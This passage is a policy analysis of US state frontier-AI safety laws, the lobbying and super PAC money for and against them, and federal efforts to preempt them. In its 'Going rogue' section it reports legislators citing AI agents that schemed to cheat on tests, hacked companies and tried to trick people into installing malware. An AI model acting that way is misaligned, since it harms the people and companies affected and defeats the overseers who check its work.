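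Toscano and Stone also ran a voting experiment in which they told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and asked whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children gained support in both parties. The experiment did not include a candidate who wanted to prevent catastrophes. The researchers caution that people's statements about changing their vote deserve some skepticism.

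It is uncertain how much any of this influences legislators. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024) compared about five million tweets on AI from the public with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. When the public tweeted more about AI in general, members of Congress tended to tweet more about it afterwards, but this did not hold for tweets about ethics. The study covers Congress before ChatGPT and can show only that public attention preceded congressional attention.

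The state record gives more direct reasons for doubt. An off switch was the most popular safety measure in the AI Policy Institute's poll, yet none of the three enacted frontier laws requires one. Support for penalties when an AI system goes rogue or helps a terrorist was about as high in Michigan, Tennessee and Utah as nationally, or higher, but none of those states had passed a full frontier-model law by October 2026.

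## Lobbying, campaign money and the organisations on each side

Polls show broad support for AI rules, but a bill also needs people to draft it, find a sponsor and bring witnesses. A few nonprofits did much of that work for frontier-model bills, and business groups with far more money opposed the bills. In the 2026 federal elections, however, groups that wanted stricter AI rules outspent those that did not.

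### The groups that promoted the bills

SB 1047 had three co-sponsors in 2024: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Secure AI Project took the Action Fund's place for SB 53 a year later, according to CalMatters' transcript of the September 2025 hearing. Secure AI also worked on the bills in Michigan and Illinois.

These groups had different reasons for wanting a frontier-model law. The Action Fund and Secure AI focus on severe risks. Economic Security California Action is mainly concerned with concentrated economic power, and it put most of its effort into CalCompute. Encode speaks for young people, and a few weeks before the hearing it took 20 high school and college students to Sacramento to ask for AI legislation.

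The network is small, so the same people reappear in different organisations. Nathan Calvin, who promoted SB 1047 for the Action Fund, is now Encode's general counsel. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53.

These groups' money is hard to trace because nonprofits generally do not have to publish their donors' names. The Center for AI Safety has received large grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes, helped start the national organization behind Economic Security California Action. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder, sent a lobbyist to support SB 53.

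Other movements joined only some of these campaigns. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's office described a coalition running "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists". At the September 2025 hearing on SB 53, nobody representing a union, child-safety group or consumer group spoke in support. These groups had little time to prepare and could have sent letters instead, so their absence does not show that they disliked the bill.

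Consumer groups put more effort into defending state AI laws in general. The Consumer Federation of America, for example, published a rebuttal to calls for Congress to block them. In New York, unions and children's online safety groups supported the RAISE Act as part of a larger package, and teachers' unions later gave money to an election group that attacked the AI industry.

### Business groups and investors

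The California Chamber of Commerce was among the most persistent opponents. In spring 2024, it wrote to legislators that responsibility for a disaster should rest with the person who intended the harm, because a developer could not foresee every use of its model. It also argued that SB 1047 would leave Californians more vulnerable by preventing companies from building AI that could protect against dangerous models made elsewhere. This argument assumes the bill would have stopped such work, but the bill required tests and safeguards and did not ban defensive AI.

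CalChamber's lobbyist on both bills, Ronak Daylami, used to be chief consultant to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which held the hearings on them. This does not imply anything improper, but it would have given her an unusually good understanding of how the committee worked, and lobbying disclosures do not show the value of such knowledge.

TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed bills in both California and Illinois. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is a partner of the Chamber of Progress, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. These associations can oppose a bill on behalf of companies that would rather not do so under their own names.

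Investors focused mostly on startups. The venture capital firm a16z argues that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders, and that some California and New York bills would burden small developers with no ties to either state. It bases this partly on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from excessively burdening interstate trade. The revenue test in the three enacted frontier laws addresses most of the complaint about small developers.

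In Illinois, the associations' main target was the audit requirement, and they complained that standards were missing. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, but it also warns that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit. For example, a company that writes that it "may" ask for outside advice complies whether or not it asks.

### How the developers' positions changed

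OpenAI changed its position the most. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and said frontier models were a federal matter. In the summer of 2025 it asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, PYMNTS reported. By May 2026 it supported SB 315, including its audit provisions.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls the pursuit of matching state laws "reverse federalism". He told Politico he thought the question had been "what kind" of regulation states such as California would adopt, not whether they would regulate. He modeled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured near-identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, mainly because people could not sue under them.

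Lehane also said OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors, who worried about losing business. Calvin, who opposed him, agrees that OpenAI pressed Governor Hochul to align the RAISE Act with SB 53. Since they disagree about most of this history, their agreement is fairly good evidence that OpenAI asked for the alignment. It is weaker evidence that the request decided the matter, because both have reason to overstate OpenAI's influence, Lehane to claim success and Calvin to assign blame. Newsom's spokesperson denied that anyone had "an outsized seat at this table".

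OpenAI's support for state laws has limits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wanted these laws to require published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned against "mission creep" and wrote that federal experts should handle highly technical reviews. The Massachusetts proposal for outside reviews of catastrophic risk goes beyond what he listed, which helps explain why OpenAI wants that state to copy Illinois.

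Anthropic came to favour stricter rules. In 2025 it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure. A year later its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, described transparency and self-reporting as measures "we don't believe are sufficient anymore". *The State AI Law War* (2026), by the California lawyer Tokmakov, quotes his remarks and describes the company's strategy as a ratchet in which each state asks for more than the last.

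| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then thought benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Supported | Supported, according to Tokmakov | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No registered position | Wanted it to match SB 53 | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | No registered position | NetChoice, its trade group, sought a veto | NetChoice opposed it |
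| Google | Lobbied against AI rules that year | No registered position | NetChoice, its trade group, sought a veto | NetChoice opposed it |

A trade group's position is only a rough guide to what each member wants. NetChoice opposed SB 315, but Google may have disliked the whole bill or only one clause of it.

### Lobbying in California

In 2025, AI and cryptocurrency companies together spent more than $39 million on lobbying, campaigns and donations requested by officials, according to state disclosures reviewed in CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). The table lists only lobbying spending, except for TechEquity, whose figure covers advocacy on state issues.

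| Organization | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | At least $4.6 million |
| Google | More than $3.5 million |
| a16z | $300,000 |
| Anthropic | More than $200,000 |
| TechEquity | Nearly $200,000 |
| OpenAI | More than $155,000 |

Meta spent about 30 times as much on lobbying as OpenAI, yet OpenAI was the company that boasted of shaping SB 53. Meta also lobbies on many subjects besides frontier models, such as social media, and the totals are not broken down by subject. Google spent $10 million in 2024, when it was fighting both AI regulation and a bill that would have made it support journalism.

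California also requires officials to report "behested payments", donations that companies make to nonprofits at an official's request. Meta made 34, worth about $1.2 million, some of them at Newsom's request. Google gave $10,000 at Wiener's request in June 2025, while he was writing SB 53. The payment is unlikely to have influenced Wiener, since it was small and he went on to regulate Google, but it shows that companies maintain relationships even with their critics.

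### The super PACs and Alex Bores

The largest sums went into elections. Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, started in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with their campaigns. Leading the Future's backers want one federal law in place of state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z gave $25 million each, and so did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, together with his wife, Anna, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

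A rival network, Public First, followed within months and called for tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Gage reports that Anthropic itself gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The $40 million therefore should not be counted as campaign spending, though it could still help the network's election work indirectly by paying for other work the network would otherwise have had to fund.

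Employees did not always side with their companies' leaders. A group called Dream NYC, which Gage lists as an ally of Public First, drew on staff from OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

Both networks concentrated on Assemblymember Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Sledge calculated from federal records that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. He finished a close second in the Democratic primary (Chenoweth 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

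Leading the Future could claim to have helped defeat Bores, the sponsor of a frontier-model law. His defeat is an unclear warning to other sponsors, because he had already got his law passed and went from local candidate to nationally known figure as the two sides spent $21.3 million for and against him. No one can say how he would have done if neither side had spent anything.

Sledge suggests that the contest made the industry more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Brockman also reportedly canceled a further $25 million donation, and Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had given to its own political groups (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them, so any link to Bores or public opinion is a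 guess.

### The November 2026 results

Gage found that AI-focused super PACs had reported $72.3 million in federal spending by November 6. Groups on the industry's side accounted for $27.9 million and groups that wanted stricter rules for $44.4 million. The $44.4 million includes spending by two groups that were less interested in catastrophic risk than in making AI companies' political money a liability for the candidates it helped.

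| Group | Supporters | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | a16z's founders, the Brockmans | Lost the three competitive races it chose, won in safe seats |
| Public First | Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers, unions of teachers and professors | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Former Democratic campaign staff lead it | All six candidates it opposed lost |

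The last two records are less impressive than they sound. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten different targets, not eleven. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that wave. Public First's results also suggest that the wave mattered, because it supported candidates of both parties and the Democrats did much better.

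In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed an opponent. Party seems to have been a better predictor than AI policy there too.

Scott Wiener, one of the Democrats Public First backed, won a seat in Congress from San Francisco. He had sponsored California's frontier law, while the sponsor of New York's lost. California will now debate its next round of frontier rules without Wiener in the state Senate, where he wrote the last two bills.

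The industry did better in California's state elections. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative races, much of it to help moderate Democrats against more progressive ones. At least nine of their candidates won. A committee called Grow California spent $24 million, and California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million.

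Money may have had more effect in contests between two Democrats because the Democratic wave could not decide them. In one Assembly district, the labor leader Ada Briceño's own campaign polling showed her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. She lost in the primary and blamed the spending.

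Larsen does not clearly belong to either side. He was one of the two main funders of Grow California, but Gage lists Larsen's federal group, You Can Push Back, as an ally of Public First. Donors to these races also cared about taxes, cryptocurrency and data centers, so votes for Pulido did not measure opinion on frontier models.

### What the money can and cannot prove

Campaign filings are good evidence of who funded a super PAC, how much it spent and which candidate it supported, but they can be incomplete. Gage gives two totals for Leading the Future's spending on the South Carolina Senate race, $3.2 million from federal records and $4.8 million from press reports, and final reports were not due until December 3.

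It is much harder to infer influence from a list of winners, because a group can raise its success rate by giving money to people who would have won anyway. Cryptocurrency's main super PAC network, Fairshake, announced a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the other 18. Leading the Future's victories in safe seats should count for less for the same reason.

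Spending records also miss the effect of unspent money. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity told CalMatters that legislators see how much political money a company has and worry that it might one day fund attacks on them. Leading the Future ended the election with more than $20 million left. If a legislator decides not to introduce a bill because of that money, there will be no payment or vote on record, and perhaps no public statement.

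OpenAI's influence on governors would barely appear in the filings, because a private conversation about jobs and investment costs little and a governor may agree for reasons unrelated to money. Interviews such as Lehane's provide some of the missing information, though he was describing his own work.

### A manufactured issue?

Some opponents of frontier-model bills argue that a few wealthy donors manufactured the concern about catastrophe. This is partly true. The same few nonprofits, which share staff and funders, promoted bills in several states, and most legislators would probably not have drafted such technical bills alone. Donors paid for people who could explain the subject and had a text ready to copy, which likely affected where and when bills appeared.

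Concern about catastrophic AI risk predated these groups' lobbying. California's legislature had endorsed principles on it in 2018, and executives of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023. Much of the later evidence came from the developers' own tests. Funding also did not guarantee legislation. Secure AI's testimony helped get Michigan's bill through one committee, but the bill then stalled, and in California business groups lobbied on a far larger scale.

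Donors' motives are a poor guide to whether a danger is real. Likewise, investors with money in AI pay for much of the opposition, but that doesn't make their arguments about startups wrong.

### Rules that burden rivals

A second suspicion is that large developers supported these laws because smaller competitors would struggle to comply. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network had objected to the cost of the Illinois audits for startups. Schweikert reported that Kudon also said $500 million in revenue is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. The strictest duties may therefore reach more companies over time.

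The claim that these laws were meant to protect the largest AI companies fits the early history badly. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic was the only large developer to support SB 53 publicly. Exempting nearly every other company from a law's main duties would also be an odd way to protect the largest ones. A company with $600 million in revenue is more exposed to those duties than a startup, but it can afford an auditor.

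Self-interest still explains part of the companies' behavior. OpenAI wanted mild, uniform rules partly because it expected some regulation anyway, and such rules would protect it from stricter ones without harming startups. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania told Schweikert that the danger was of modest standards getting "locked in as the long-term norm". Anthropic may gain because rules that require what it already does cost it less than they cost large rivals such as Google or OpenAI.

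### Whether catastrophe crowded out present harms

Critics also fear that attention to catastrophe takes time and political effort away from addressing harms such as discrimination, but the number of laws gives little support to this. *Debunking The Deregulators*, the Consumer Federation's rebuttal (Winters and Weiland, 2025), counted 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025 and 219 signed into law by August 11. None of the 219 could have been a full frontier-model law, because California did not enact the first one until September.

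Bills on catastrophic risk and bills on present harms have often failed together. GovTech reported that of about 60 bills to restrain the technology industry in California in 2024, fewer than 20 passed, many of them in weaker form. The failures included SB 1047, the main catastrophic-risk bill. If one cause had crowded out the other, the bills on present harms should have done better when SB 1047 failed.

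Catastrophic-risk arguments could draw attention away from other AI issues in ways that bill counts would not show. A committee might spend an afternoon on engineered pandemics that it would otherwise have spent on hiring software, or a governor might sign a frontier AI law and feel that AI had been dealt with. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

In the 2026 campaign, more immediate concerns seem to have crowded out catastrophic risk. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, found advertisements on "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress or governor. Most linked the industry to the cost of living, data centers or corruption, and only some warned of AI's dangers. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. Even the groups that wanted AI safety laws were describing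 the technology as a threat to jobs, children and the environment, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

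## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The donors behind Leading the Future wanted Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal one, but Congress has not done so. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and President Trump then tried to discourage such laws by executive order. White House opposition probably stopped a frontier-model bill in Utah. In 2026, members of Congress began copying the state laws' definitions into bills that would override those laws.

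### The 99 to 1 vote

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The letter *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, by Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, quoted this text and opposed the ban. Senators shortened the ban to five years as a compromise, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

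The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about catastrophic risk. The ban would also have blocked state laws on deepfakes, lending and self-driving cars, so a senator who cared about any of these had a reason to oppose it. No state had yet enacted a frontier-model law. But the vote greatly affected later state laws, because California could not have enforced SB 53 under the ban.

### The executive order

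Trump next asked Congress to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defense bill. When that failed too, he signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order relied on pressure. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones by March 11, 2026. It also threatened states' broadband funding, which had some effect on Virginia's legislators.

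Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued over the act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not deal with discrimination, so that argument would not work against them. A challenge to them would need another basis, such as the claim that they burden interstate trade. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit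 Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the Commerce Department had not yet published its list, so it was unclear which laws might be challenged next. Colorado's legislators replaced their act in May, and California's frontier law has remained in force all year.

The order does not seem to have discouraged states in general. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Six months after the order, Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI.

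### Utah's HB 286

Utah is the clearest test of federal pressure, because Republicans run the state and a Republican, Representative Doug Fiefia, sponsored its AI bill, HB 286. The bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the enacted laws and put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), these developers would have had to publish a public safety plan. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could be expected to access.

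A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286. On February 12, 2026, the White House sent the state's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that went against its AI agenda. The memo contained no legal argument or proposed amendments. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was also pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill.

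Days later, the House majority leader moved to "circle" HB 286, or set it aside without a vote, and the House never took it up again, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Broadband Breakfast writes that the bill died in the Senate, but the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker shows only House steps, ending with a return to the House Rules Committee on March 3.

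The White House certainly intervened, and the timing suggests that it made the difference. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states writing laws that touch on national security (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). He also said the House would "for sure" go ahead with another of Fiefia's bills, on companion chatbots, and the House passed it. House leaders were therefore not hostile to Fiefia or to AI regulation in general. They may have had their own doubts about HB 286, since Republican leaders in Utah already objected to regulating how companies develop AI. It is unknown whether the bill would have passed the Senate.

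Fiefia emphasized child safety when he argued for HB 286, but this did not protect the bill. On the House floor he told the story of Adam, a teenager who he said had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. In committee he said the bill only asked companies to explain how they would keep children and the public safe. The law firm Mintz (2026) pointed out that Trump's order had hinted it would spare state laws on child safety, and an opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of going back on that compromise. The administration could have answered that HB 286 was only partly about children, because it would also have regulated frontier models that no child used. Combining child safety with frontier-model regulation may win over legislators, but it did not satisfy the White House.

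Fiefia did not suffer politically for it. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he will join the Utah Senate in 2027. Many factors affect local primaries, so the result does not show that voters endorsed his bill.

### The groups that opposed preemption

Federal attempts to preempt, or override, state AI laws brought together people who agreed on little else about AI. The letter by Gonzalez and colleagues came from eight state legislators and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Two of the legislators were Michelle Maldonado and James Maroney, whose bills on algorithmic discrimination had failed in Virginia and Connecticut. Later in 2025, attorneys general of both parties from 35 states and the District of Columbia wrote to congressional leaders. New York's attorney general led the effort with those of North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire,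 according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*.

| Statement | Main argument | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025 | The Constitution reserves powers to the states, and Congress has no rules of its own | Two brief mentions |
| Attorneys general, 2025 | States must be able to protect residents while Congress does not act | None in the passages Insurance Journal quotes |
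| ParentsRISE!, a parents' group, February 2026 | Companies escape responsibility for harm to children | None in the passages Cabrera quotes |
| 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, June 2026 | Companies would use federal preemption in court to strike down state laws | None in the passage Broadband Breakfast quotes |

These letters rest mostly on states' rights and on harm that people have already suffered. The attorneys general warned of "disastrous consequences for our communities", but that could refer to almost any harm. Gonzalez and colleagues mention catastrophic risks at the end of a list of voters' worries, and again when they object that the ban would stop states from holding companies liable for catastrophic damage. The coalition therefore protected frontier-model laws without having to agree that they were needed. That made it easier to assemble, but the number of signatures is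 weak evidence of how much support those laws had.

Some Republicans went further in 2026. In September, Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, called for a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which had been in HB 286. Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, reported that other Republican governors had also asked for federal guardrails, while Trump called concerns about AI a "HOAX". Cox wanted the federal government to act, so his aims differed somewhat from those of the attorneys general.

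Child-safety and AI safety groups have since worked together on catastrophic risk itself. On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and another nonprofit sued five leading AI companies. They want to stop the development of systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

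### "Going rogue"

On September 3, 2026, the sponsors of the three state laws made a much starker argument in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which Daniel Didech, Mary Edly-Allen and Scott Wiener also signed. They warned that much of society's digital infrastructure was at risk if researchers could not reliably keep models from "going rogue". They cited recent reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

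The five called on frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it among themselves, and third parties could verify their compliance. Development would slow until progress on safety overtook progress on capabilities. The sponsors wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe, though they did not want it to replace government action.

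When a colleague asked Wiener a year earlier what could destroy the human race, he did not mention loss of control, and in July 2026 Edly-Allen only hinted at it in a joke. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face probably made the subject easier to raise. The statement also implies that the sponsors' own laws are not enough, since none of those laws requires a company to slow down, though the statement itself has no legal force. Only the five lead sponsors signed it, so it is good evidence of how their public arguments changed but not of what the legislators who voted for their bills believe.

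### State definitions in federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Both proposals borrow heavily from the state laws. The table relies on the Future of Privacy Forum for the draft and on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office for the bill.

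| Subject | Enacted state laws | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Scale of a catastrophe | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Similar, but not limited to one incident | Same as state laws |
| Expert help that counts | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Broadly the same as state laws | Also cyber weapons |
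| Outside checks | Annual audits in Illinois | Licensed verifiers, every six months | Annual audits, plus ongoing assessment of the very largest developers |
| Effect on state laws | Not applicable | Blocks those on model development for three years | Blocks new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |

Some of the changes fill gaps in the state laws, such as the FRONTIER Act's addition of cyber weapons. The bill also identifies large developers partly by their AI spending, so it would cover some that the states' revenue test leaves out. The June draft did not limit mandatory reporting to incidents that caused harm, so OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face hack.

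The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use for up to 90 days at a time after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state has. In exchange, states would lose much of their role. The preemption clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the summary. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a similar exchange. According to her office, her bill would require protocols against catastrophic risk and preempt state laws on the same subject.

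Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* that the federal bill Anthropic proposed in October 2026 used the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. Anthropic already knew the wording because it had supported SB 53. The reuse shows that state legislators largely set the terms of the federal debate. But a definition that companies already follow is convenient to copy, so the reuse is not evidence that anyone in Congress had examined whether 50 casualties was the right number.

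None of these proposals has become law. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers and create a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to start again, under Democratic majorities in both chambers.

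### The case for one national rule

Catastrophic risk is a better subject for a single national rule than most of what states regulate. A company trains one model and offers it in every state, an engineered pandemic would cross state borders, and federal agencies have the expertise on weapons. A national regulator could also license auditors and halt a dangerous model nationwide, while a company facing many state regulators might spend its time on paperwork instead of safety. If California's rules become the national standard by default, people in other states have to live with decisions by legislators they cannot vote out. Obernolte made part of this case when he said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

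Supporters of preemption also argue that a patchwork of state laws would help China catch up. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Congresswoman Trahan calls this argument "debunked" because California has had a frontier law since January and is still home to many of the top AI companies. That is too strong, because eleven months under a law that mostly requires disclosure can show that light rules do not drive companies out quickly, but not what stricter or conflicting rules would do.

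The better reply is that a good case for a federal law does not justify blocking state laws before one exists. Gonzalez and colleagues said that choosing between a coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws was a false choice, because the real alternative to the patchwork in 2025 was almost no law at all. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 specialists in early 2025, who thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. The patchwork is also still small, since the three state laws share most of their text.

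This reply is a good argument against the moratorium but a weaker one against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state duties with federal ones. The dispute over that bill is about when the replacement would happen and whether states could go further than the federal rules. One endorsement of the bill, reprinted by Capitol Releases, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project had complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A federal ceiling is risky if the federal rule is too weak, or if a president who thinks the danger is a hoax declines to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the enforcement problem by letting state attorneys general seek penalties under the federal law.

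Trahan has since moved toward Haworth's position. On November 19 she published a revised outline that would let more protective state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reported. She also wants developers to report near misses, which the enacted state laws mostly do not require. Her revision would protect states against a weak federal rule, but developers would lose the uniformity that made them want a federal law. Massachusetts would provide a concrete example of this trade-off if it enacts its stricter reviews in January.
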